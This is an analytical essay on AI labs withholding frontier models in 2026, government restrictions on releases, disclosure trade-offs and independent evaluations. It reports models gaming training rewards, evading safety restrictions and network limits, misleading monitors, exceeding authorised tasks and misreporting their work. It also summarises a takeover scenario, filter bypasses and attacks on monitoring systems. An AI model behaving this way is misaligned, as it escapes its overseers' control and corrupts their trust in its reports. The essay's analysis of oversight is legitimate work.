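OpenAI was more explicit about its own model. In September it announced that an unreleased model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In October the company posted solutions to hundreds of other mathematical problems. Many solutions are better evidence of general ability than one famous result, which might owe a lot to luck or a gifted collaborator, but readers would still need to know how many problems the model tried and failed to solve.

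Checking a proof also can't establish that it is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing papers. On the website that listed the problems, "open" meant that the site's owner didn't know of a solution. The mathematics was fine, but the manager's claim about the model was wrong. Some problems in a list of hundreds may well have forgotten solutions, whereas a solution to the Riemann hypothesis could not go unnoticed.

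### What staff and executives say

Executives sometimes mention unreleased models in interviews. In August 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a newsletter writer that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This admission goes against the company's interest, which makes it fairly credible, but it is too vague to act on. A reader can't tell which models Altman meant or whether the misalignment involved falsifying a test result or breaking into a computer.

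On 24 November Axios published a report based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, the report's main claim is that the companies' unreleased models are far more capable than their public ones and that researchers have no reliable way to control them. The sources described models that learn to exploit their training rewards and get around safety restrictions. Some advanced models also hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations to the people monitoring them.

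Yeni Şafak's *Models seen as too powerful to release* reports that some staff thought they could solve the problems, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An intermediate option was to offer the models' abilities through business, scientific and mathematical products without releasing the full models to the public.

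Accounts from two dozen sources at two companies are good evidence that the worry is widespread and the debate is real, and the companies' replies support this. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. In the replies that Business Today and Yeni Şafak reported, neither company disputed that its internal models were ahead.

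The report is much weaker evidence about the size of the gap. "Far more capable" is not a measurement, and the sources are anonymous, so readers can't tell who had used the models and who had heard about them from colleagues. Some of the fears were also about the future. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* quotes a researcher who said models would be able to trick people if companies kept trying to make them much smarter.

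"Far more capable" is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in August that Model 2 was only slightly more capable than Mythos 5. The two claims may both be true, since Anthropic had four more months to train new models after the period the risk report covered, and some sources may have had OpenAI's models in mind. Outsiders can't tell without a score, a date and the name of a model. Representative Greg Casar responded to the report by saying that the American people deserved to hear directly from the employees, who could then be asked for those details.

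### What the public gets wrong

People who see only released models can misjudge how fast AI is improving. According to thezvi, Anthropic's public models are consistent with progress that jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate, but including the internal models shows the pace of improvement rising steadily. Adding the newest internal models raised one estimate of Anthropic's speed from 1.7 to 1.9 times its earlier rate, the figure METR also gave in its November assessment of the company. A legislator who relied on the public models could reasonably have thought there was more time to write rules than there was.

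People can also mistake a withheld model for a harmless one. According to Business Today, the Axios report linked unreleased models to the break-in at Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE reports that one of the Claude models that broke into outside organisations during Anthropic's tests was also unreleased. These organisations could not have prepared for models they had never heard of. METR gives the less dramatic example of a company's internal image generator, which may produce photorealistic pictures of anything because it lacks the public version's filters. People who have tried only the public version may believe a striking photograph that they would doubt if they knew what the internal one could do.

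Some people make the opposite mistake and imagine that companies are hiding something close to magic. After the Axios report, one commentator announced that a "cognitive nuclear bomb" was near. Secrecy encourages such claims because nobody outside the companies has the figures to contradict them.

If a developer never releases a model, there may also be no system card to correct either mistake, because developers normally write one for a launch. Under the policy Anthropic described in April, if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report, it must publish a discussion of the new model's risks before the next report. This duty did not apply to Model 2, however capable it was, because Anthropic kept it in-house. Some lawmakers have proposed duties that would also cover internal use.

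For now, the public learns about models like Model 2 mainly from the risk reports Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The August report was already a month out of date when it appeared. If the next one came six months later, readers would by then be relying on seven-month-old information. At METR's doubling time, the length of task that models can complete would have almost quadrupled over those seven months.

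## Is delaying a release good for the public, and who may order it?

A company can narrow the gap between the models it has and those the public can use by releasing models sooner, but dangerous abilities then reach everyone sooner too. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government each held back a model at least once. Whether the public benefited depends on what each delay achieved and what the company did with the model in the meantime.

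### What a delay can achieve

The usual argument for delay is that it gives defenders time. Project Glasswing gave them a head start with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI did something similar in September. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI first limited the model to businesses so that they could deal with vulnerabilities. The value of a head start depends on how long attackers must wait to get a comparable model elsewhere.

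A developer can also use the time to repair faults in the model or its safeguards. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before it launched the model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). But some faults appear only when outsiders use a model, so the need to find and repair faults favours a limited release over no release. OpenAI, for example, gave GPT-5.6 to a few partners partly to learn whether its filters would interrupt legitimate work.

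Withholding a model also prevents rivals from distilling it. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models. Competitors without access also can't use the model to speed up their own AI research.

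A developer can also hold back one ability instead of a whole model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that OpenAI planned to release GPT-6 Astra broadly but reserve its most powerful hacking abilities for trusted testers. OpenAI warned that the filters that make this possible might slow or stop legitimate work. At about the same time, Anthropic loosened its own filters after customers complained, and said that users would see 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reason both to keep customers happy and to look careful.

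### Why delay might make things worse

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from mid-2026, argues against delay. Its main concerns are two catastrophes, an AI system taking control in pursuit of goals nobody gave it and a small group using AI to take control. The author calls the post unpolished and the conclusion tentative.

The argument starts with a company's staff using a new model to help build the next one. If the model has goals of its own and does most of the research by itself, it can build a successor that shares those goals. By the time the company considers releasing the successor, the best chance to intervene has passed. The post illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, which works against human interests. By December, company and government leaders defer to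 Agent-5. A descendant of Agent-5 kills people in 2030, and a safety test at that point would come years too late.

One reply is that the company could choose never to release such a model. The post calls this possible in theory but very unlikely in practice. A model able to take control might also be able to look safe in tests, or to outmanoeuvre the people trying to contain it. Competition between companies or countries would add pressure to release such a useful model. The model might also escape, or someone might steal its weights and run it.

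The next premise is that a wide gap leaves society unable to see what is happening, because people judge AI by the older, public models. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see the fastest progress, which contributes to the weak response. The author thinks a limited release like Project Glasswing misses most of the benefit, because wide use reveals a model's true abilities and makes people aware of them.

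Finally, access spreads power, because a company that keeps the best model to itself has an advantage over everyone else, as does anyone it shares the model with. Public release also gives safety researchers a better model to study and lets people build tools that help others reason and cooperate. The author concludes that companies shouldn't delay release unless they also slow down development and internal use. In a footnote, the author adds that companies should ideally release models nearly able to automate AI research before using them for that research.

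### What the author concedes

The post's author accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but finds the effect unclear over one to five years and expects delay to do more harm than good after that. The balance also differs between fields. Attackers probably have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology than in hacking, but a model can refuse dangerous biology requests with less harm to defenders than if it refused dangerous hacking requests.

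The author even describes a delay strategy that might work against misuse. Developers would always keep their public models behind the frontier to give defenders as large a lead as possible. This would be expensive and take discipline. If a company then released a much stronger model all at once, people would be less prepared for it than if they had seen each step.

A larger concession is that public release helps rivals, who can use the model for their own research or distil it. This brings dangerous systems closer and shrinks the leader's lead. The author calls this plausibly the biggest downside of release and guesses that the benefits outweigh it, but gives little argument for this. The downside is more serious than it looks if, as the post argues, the danger begins when AI does AI research, because releasing a model that is good at AI research lets the danger begin in more companies.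 Safeguards could block this use, and the post notes that Anthropic has begun trying to block it.

### Which premises carry the argument

If the premise about internal use is true, delaying a release is not enough to prevent a takeover, though it might still reduce misuse. The claim that delay does harm has to rest on the premises about the gap and about power.

The harm from the gap depends on how long the delay lasts and how much people can learn without using the model. At recent rates of progress, a six-week delay hides a modest improvement, while a year's delay would hide an enormous one. Disclosure can close part of the gap, as when Anthropic's risk report on Model 2 gave legislators useful facts about a model they couldn't try. But months of documents and partner reports didn't settle the dispute over Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws, which supports the author's view.

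The premise that releasing a model spreads power is weaker when a company sells the model as a service, because users have access only while the company and the government permit it. In June 2026, every Fable 5 user lost access in a single evening. Downloadable weights would spread power more durably but would also make misuse and copying much harder to stop.

The argument assumes that internal work continues at full speed during a delay, which isn't always true. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's stated reason was that the risks of developing and testing models internally were growing, which is close to the argument's first premise. The company had also begun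 requiring monitoring that used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Anthropic later postponed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

When the post appeared, its author considered the risk of catastrophe from models like Mythos quite low, but by September OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking. The author concedes that delay has a short-term benefit, and because the risk of misuse has changed, that benefit is probably larger now. A short delay to fix a known fault looks easy to defend, particularly if the company tells people about the model. It is much harder to defend an open-ended delay during which staff use the model heavily and say little about it.

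### The order of 12 June

On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department sent it a letter requiring a licence before it could give either model to foreign nationals anywhere, including those in the United States and its own employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users.

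The department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, but never one this broad. The public could read this letter only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

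The letter did give a security reason. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for this worry in what the public already knew about the models' hacking abilities. But the Harvard Law Review essay points out that the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would make possible, or why a rule about a few named countries should keep the models from the citizens of every country.

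The evidence became public gradually, mostly through Anthropic, the company under restriction. On the first day, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a way around Fable 5's filters. On 30 June, it said Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight models tested on writing the exploit succeeded, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5.

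If Anthropic is right, foreign spies could still get elsewhere whatever the order kept from them. The government could reasonably answer that a trick that unlocks a harmless task might later unlock a dangerous one, and that it had to act before finding out. Outsiders couldn't judge between these positions because Anthropic's account doesn't name the code or include the prompts they would need to repeat the comparison.

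Administration officials also complained about Anthropic's conduct, saying that Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). If that was the real reason, the order was partly a penalty for how Anthropic responded, and a reader of the letter would not have known it.

### How the government lifted it

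The letter applied "until further notice", as News Times (2026) reported, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. It set no conditions for ending the restriction. US officials did tell Anthropic that they would lift the limits once it had addressed their security concerns, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. That condition is hard to meet when the written concern is so general.

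On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated the risk of diversion and found appropriate safeguards in place, but Axios could not establish how Anthropic had met the concerns. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

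By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and computing power for joint research. The public can't tell whether the filter, the promises or something else persuaded the department. The decision is harder to explain because, according to Anthropic, the government's own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

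The department explained so little that people guessed at its motives. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some saw the order as further punishment for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had provoked the order by describing its product "as a munition in every press release". Dean Ball, a former official in the same administration, couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Just Security suggested that the department could end the speculation by publishing what the threat was, what steps would remove it and how likely other models were to share it.

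### May Commerce do this, and should it?

The department's legal power is in doubt. It controls exports, and it has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Fable users only send questions and receive answers, without ever seeing the weights or the source code. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as releasing the technology.

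Mayer Brown adds that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access, which suggests it didn't have them yet. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order did not meet that description. Anthropic had an interest in criticising the order, which had shut down its newest product. But the process it proposed would bind Anthropic too, and the company later asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers.

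Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler denied acting on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive and said the order was based on the department's own evaluation of the risks. He described no findings from that evaluation in the exchanges that S&P Global reported. Other departments had not reviewed the decision, and Kessler said the law didn't require them to. When asked about writing more rules, he replied that more regulation did not mean more national security.

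Speed is the best argument for the letter. The department acted within three days of the launch, and a public process with hearings might have taken months while people used the model. But the need for speed only justifies acting before explaining publicly. A statute could let the department impose a short emergency block, then require it to publish its reasons or lift the block within a fixed number of days. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

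### The request to limit GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order, the government delayed a model by request instead of by order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. An unnamed source said the model had "Mythos-like" capability and the administration wanted to be sure of the safeguards.

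Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June, after showing it to the government for a month. Accounts differ on who chose those companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that OpenAI had told the government about the partners' participation. But Sam Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026).

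OpenAI disclosed far more about this model than Commerce had about Fable 5. It published a system card and reported that the strongest version, Sol, performed about as well as Mythos Preview on the ExploitBench hacking test while producing a third as much text. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found flaws and the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack by itself, so OpenAI rated it below its Critical threshold for hacking. These results make the unnamed source's reason believable. The government wanted limits on a model below OpenAI's threshold, so it was not using that threshold to decide.

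OpenAI gave two reasons for the limited launch in its announcement. It said it was acting at the government's request, and that this arrangement should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them. It also said a phased release made sense because tests can't capture every way people might use a model. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI would have limited the launch without the request.

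It is also unclear how free OpenAI was to refuse. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its limits as voluntary. An executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary scheme, under which companies may give the government a model up to 30 days before release. But Anthropic had just lost two models to an export order, and Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path. A request backed by that threat is closer to an order, but it leaves no written decision for a court or a journalist to examine.

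The condition for ending the limits was public, but only in outline. OpenAI said the government supported a broad launch within weeks, as long as the additional testing raised no concerns. Neither OpenAI nor the government said what would count as a concern. The executive order gave officials until August to create a lasting process for deciding which models need this attention, but that process is classified, so outsiders may not learn much more from it.

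### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. As far as anyone has reported, no government had asked it to do this. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what it had done. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at continuing to work when a task became difficult, as OpenAI had wanted, but that persistence can also lead a model past the limits its user has set.

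This decision concerned the model's behaviour, while the two in June concerned hacking ability. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, which sounded more dangerous and had a Critical rating, earlier in the month. The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes carried on without asking permission and turned to outside tools even when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says the model also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which The Wall Street Journal did not name.

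This decision is separate from an incident OpenAI announced the same week, which involved a different model, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

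OpenAI deserves credit for shelving a model at a commercial cost and naming the kind of failure, but its explanation is difficult to test. The UK AI Security Institute found that the released GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, so outsiders could compare that model's behaviour with OpenAI's account. For GPT-6.1 Astra, they had only Jain's description. Jain was also discussing the public release, and did not say whether OpenAI's staff would go on using the model.

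### What a checkable explanation would contain

In all three cases, the public learned who couldn't use the model more precisely than why.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decided** | Commerce Department, by order | OpenAI, at the White House's request | OpenAI |
| **Evidence** | None in the letter; Anthropic later described Amazon's report | Test results and a system card from OpenAI | Kinds of failure, without scores |
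| **Standard** | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, with no threshold | "Mythos-like" ability, according to an unnamed source | A "bar" that OpenAI did not define |
| **Scope** | All foreign nationals; in practice, all users | Everyone except about 20 companies | No public release |
| **Condition for lifting** | None in the letter | No concerns in further testing | None; OpenAI would investigate the cause |

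An explanation is checkable if later facts could show that it is wrong. It should first name who made the decision and under what law, policy or request. For GPT-5.6, that would have shown whether OpenAI could have refused.

The evidence should follow a reporting standard for tests, such as STREAM. It should also include results for models that people can already use, because withholding a model protects nobody from an ability that those models already offer. The argument over Fable 5 was mostly about this comparison. An independent tester with Amazon's prompts could probably have settled that part of the argument in days.

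A developer should set its standard for release before testing a model and apply the same standard to the next one. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for two faults, one of which was poor reporting on its own work. Yet in November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, whose reports on its work were less complete than GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been better overall, but without a published standard, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it met the one that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

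Governments need a standard too. After the June order, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The standard would score each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on how much ability the method adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily people can find it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score low on added ability. Anthropic had a stake in that result, so someone else should do the scoring.

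The scope of the restriction should cover use inside the company, because a model that staff use every day poses different risks from one that nobody runs. The decision-maker should also state the condition for lifting the restriction, who will judge whether the developer has met it, and the date of the next decision. Once the restriction ends, the decision-maker should say what changed.

None of this has to be long. For example, OpenAI could have written (the figures are invented) that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its permissions in 6% of 1,000 runs of a named test, compared with 3% for GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI releases no model above 4%. It could also have said that staff may use the model only under monitoring, and that it would retest the model and report the result by the end of the year. Such a statement would give attackers almost no help. The Commerce Department had a better reason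 not to describe Amazon's technique, since doing so might have helped people attack Fable 5 before Anthropic had blocked the technique. But the department could still have published its standard, the condition for lifting the order, and a date for reviewing the order.

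## What if publishing the facts would itself do harm?

Amazon's way around Fable 5's filters is riskier to publish than most facts about a model, but developers and governments also withhold other facts because they expect publication to cause harm. They are sometimes right, but the argument is also convenient for them, because readers who can't see a fact can't judge whether it was dangerous. Outsiders can still ask what kind of harm the developer expects, and whether anyone could check its claims without publishing the fact.

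### Who gets hurt

Publication can help people misuse a model. The clearest case is publishing a working attack on unpatched software. A detailed account of a biology test could do similar damage if it listed the steps where a beginner got stuck and succeeded with the model's help, since other beginners would learn which steps to ask about.

Publishing the facts can also weaken safeguards. Once a developer publishes the questions in a private test, later models may learn them in training and recognise the test. Details of how a monitoring system works are sensitive too. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to watch its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. The public can safely know that much, but instructions for exploiting an unrepaired vulnerability would mainly help an intruder.

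A third harm is that publication can help rivals make faster progress. If a leading company published a table showing how it divides its computing power between different kinds of training, competitors could use it to decide how to divide their own. Finally, publication can expose trade secrets that have little to do with speed or safety. The data Anthropic showed METR in autumn 2026 included records of which staff members had contributed to its progress, which a competitor could use for recruiting.

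Misuse and weaker safeguards hurt the public, while the loss of a trade secret mostly hurts its owner. Helping rivals may do both, because the company can lose its lead and, if faster progress is dangerous, everyone else faces greater risk. So even when a company sincerely and correctly gives a safety reason for keeping a commercial secret, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether safety or commercial interest drove the decision.

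Disclosure rules can also discourage developers from looking for bad news. PulseAugur's summary of a METR note from June 2025 lists this among the drawbacks of disclosure, along with leaks of competitive information. As a remedy, METR suggested sharing information in tiers, so that a government body, an outside researcher or a trusted intermediary could see what the public could not.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

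Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined when publishing AI research raises the risk of misuse and when it lowers it. Publication informs both attackers and defenders, so the outcome depends on what each side can do with the knowledge.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another, and whether they have the skill and equipment to apply it. Publishing something attackers already know or can't use does little harm. Publication helps defenders only if people are willing to work on a solution once they know about the problem, a good solution exists, and defenders can spread it to everyone at risk at a reasonable cost.

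Software flaws often meet these conditions. A programmer can usually repair the code, and an update can reach millions of machines cheaply. Many computer security researchers therefore favour disclosure, and AI researchers borrowed much of their thinking about publication from that field. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that the conclusion may not hold for AI. Many misuses of AI exploit people and institutions rather than code, and no update can make readers immune to convincing fake text. The problem can be even worse in biology, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

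Their framework concerns research that others can apply. Much of the information outsiders want from AI developers is less useful to an attacker, because it measures an ability without explaining how to get it. For example, nobody could learn how to hack from the UK AI Security Institute's scores for Mythos Preview. An attacker might use such scores to choose between available models, so in this respect it is safer to publish test results for an internal-only model than for one on sale. The main exception is that an impressive result may encourage somebody to steal the model's weights.

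The framework also shows why the same fact can be dangerous to publish in one month and safe in another. In April 2026, attackers had no obvious other way to learn about the unrepaired flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and maintainers needed time to fix them. Once maintainers had fixed the flaws and users had installed the updates, publishing the details would mostly help programmers avoid the same mistakes.

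### Delay, summary figures and redaction

Delaying publication helps when the facts will become less harmful with time. Security researchers usually report a flaw to the software's maintainers in private and publish the details after a deadline, often 90 days. The deadline gives maintainers a reason to hurry and assures everyone else that the secrecy will end. A training method also loses its commercial value as competitors discover it or develop a better one, so a developer could publish many of its old commercial secrets after a year or two and lose little. Delay doesn't help with instructions for making a pathogen, which would be about as dangerous in ten years as they are now.

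A developer can also publish totals and withhold the details. Anthropic could have given the false-alarm rate that critics wanted for Mythos Preview without describing any unfixed flaw. Such summaries are limited, however, because the developer usually chooses which figures to include.

If a developer marks its redactions, readers can at least see that something is missing. They learn more if the developer also gives the reason for each redaction and states whether its conclusions depend on what it removed. They still can't tell whether a hidden passage was dangerous or merely embarrassing, so they need someone who has read both versions. Anthropic made this possible in 2025 by giving METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, as METR describes in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

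The arrangement for Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was weaker. The report's section on automated research relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR reviewed the argument but not whether Anthropic had been right to leave this evidence out. A developer that omits sensitive material from the start may therefore escape the scrutiny that a visible redaction would attract.

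### How a hash proves prior knowledge

A company can prove that it knew something on a certain date without revealing what it knew. The cryptographic hashes that Anthropic published in April 2026 for unrepaired flaws work this way.

A hash function computes a short code from a document of any length. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns the three letters "abc" into a 64-character code that begins with ba7816bf. If one letter changes, the code changes completely. Anyone who has the document can compute the code quickly, but there is no practical way to recover the document from the code unless someone can guess what the document says.

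Suppose a company describes a flaw in a document d in April. It computes the hash

h = H(d)

and publishes only h. In July, after the maintainers have fixed the flaw, the company publishes d. Anyone can now compute H(d) and compare the result with the code from April. If the two match, the company had exactly this text in April. To cheat, it would have needed to prepare two different documents with the same hash. With SHA-256 this should take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than anyone could carry out, unless the function has an undiscovered weakness.

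The method needs adjusting when the secret is easy to guess. For example, a company might want to commit to a whole-number safety threshold between 0% and 100% before it runs a test. An outsider could hash all 101 possible values and see which one matches the published hash. To prevent this, the company adds a long random number r to the document d, publishes the hash H(r, d), and reveals r and d together at the end.

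A matching hash proves that the company had a text, but not that the text is true. This is a small problem for software flaws, because once the description is public, programmers can check the old code for the flaw. It is a larger problem for test scores, because the revealed document shows only what the company wrote down at the time.

A company could also publish a hundred hashes and later reveal only the twenty documents that make it look good. A promise to reveal all of them by a fixed date, whatever they contain, would prevent this. With that promise, hashes could be useful for much more than software flaws. For example, OpenAI could have published a hash of its release standard before testing GPT-6.1 Astra and revealed the standard afterwards. Outsiders would then have known that OpenAI had not changed the standard to fit the result.

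### Four companies and a silent exit

Instead of publishing the material, a developer can also let a third-party evaluator see it and publish a judgement about it. METR has run two large exercises of this kind, which show that the terms of the arrangement matter a great deal.

For the Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR sent them a draft as notice a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. This gave METR more independence than earlier agreements, which had required it to submit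 some of its evaluations to companies for approval.

Each company also kept the power to leave the exercise at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not announce that it had left. Readers therefore can't tell whether any company started besides the four that finished. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the published report will make the industry look safer than it is. METR presumably agreed not to announce departures because some companies would not have joined otherwise. Publishing how many companies joined and how many left, without naming them, would have shown readers whether any had dropped out.

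The companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves. METR promised to note this only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective decision. Some interesting supporting details were left out without any note. If there is no note, a reader can conclude that METR still stood by its findings, but the companies may have removed some information.

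METR was unusually frank about how its need for good working relationships affected the report. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment, and tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies. An evaluator without those relationships might also have dropped claims it couldn't defend. The missing comparisons are a greater loss to readers, because a customer or legislator would want to know if one of the four companies was much worse than the others.

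METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the pilot the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risks to date. That may well be true, given how little had come before it. METR also wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's second exercise, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examined a single company in much more depth, studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, internal surveys and company analyses, and conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases and excluded particularly sensitive topics from the interviews.

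METR published its main result on 5 November. Scores on Anthropic's general index of ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate is the slope of a line fitted to the scores after October 2025, divided by the slope of a line fitted to the scores before it. If the index had been rising by 10 points a year and then began to rise by 19, for example, the ratio would be 1.9. The estimate was 1.7 in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, and thezvi credits newer internal models with raising it. Those models are at the recent end of the second line, where a few high scores can change its slope considerably. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three recent ones as Models 2, 3 and 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October.

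The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations METR offered for the difference. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. After weighing the other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising.

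Much of that other evidence is missing from the public report. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic allowed publication of METR's highest-level conclusions about risk, but it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

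The losses include the detailed description of the data and the analysis of what might slow further progress. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, and outsiders can't see why. It also guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Most of the reasoning for that number is gone too, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

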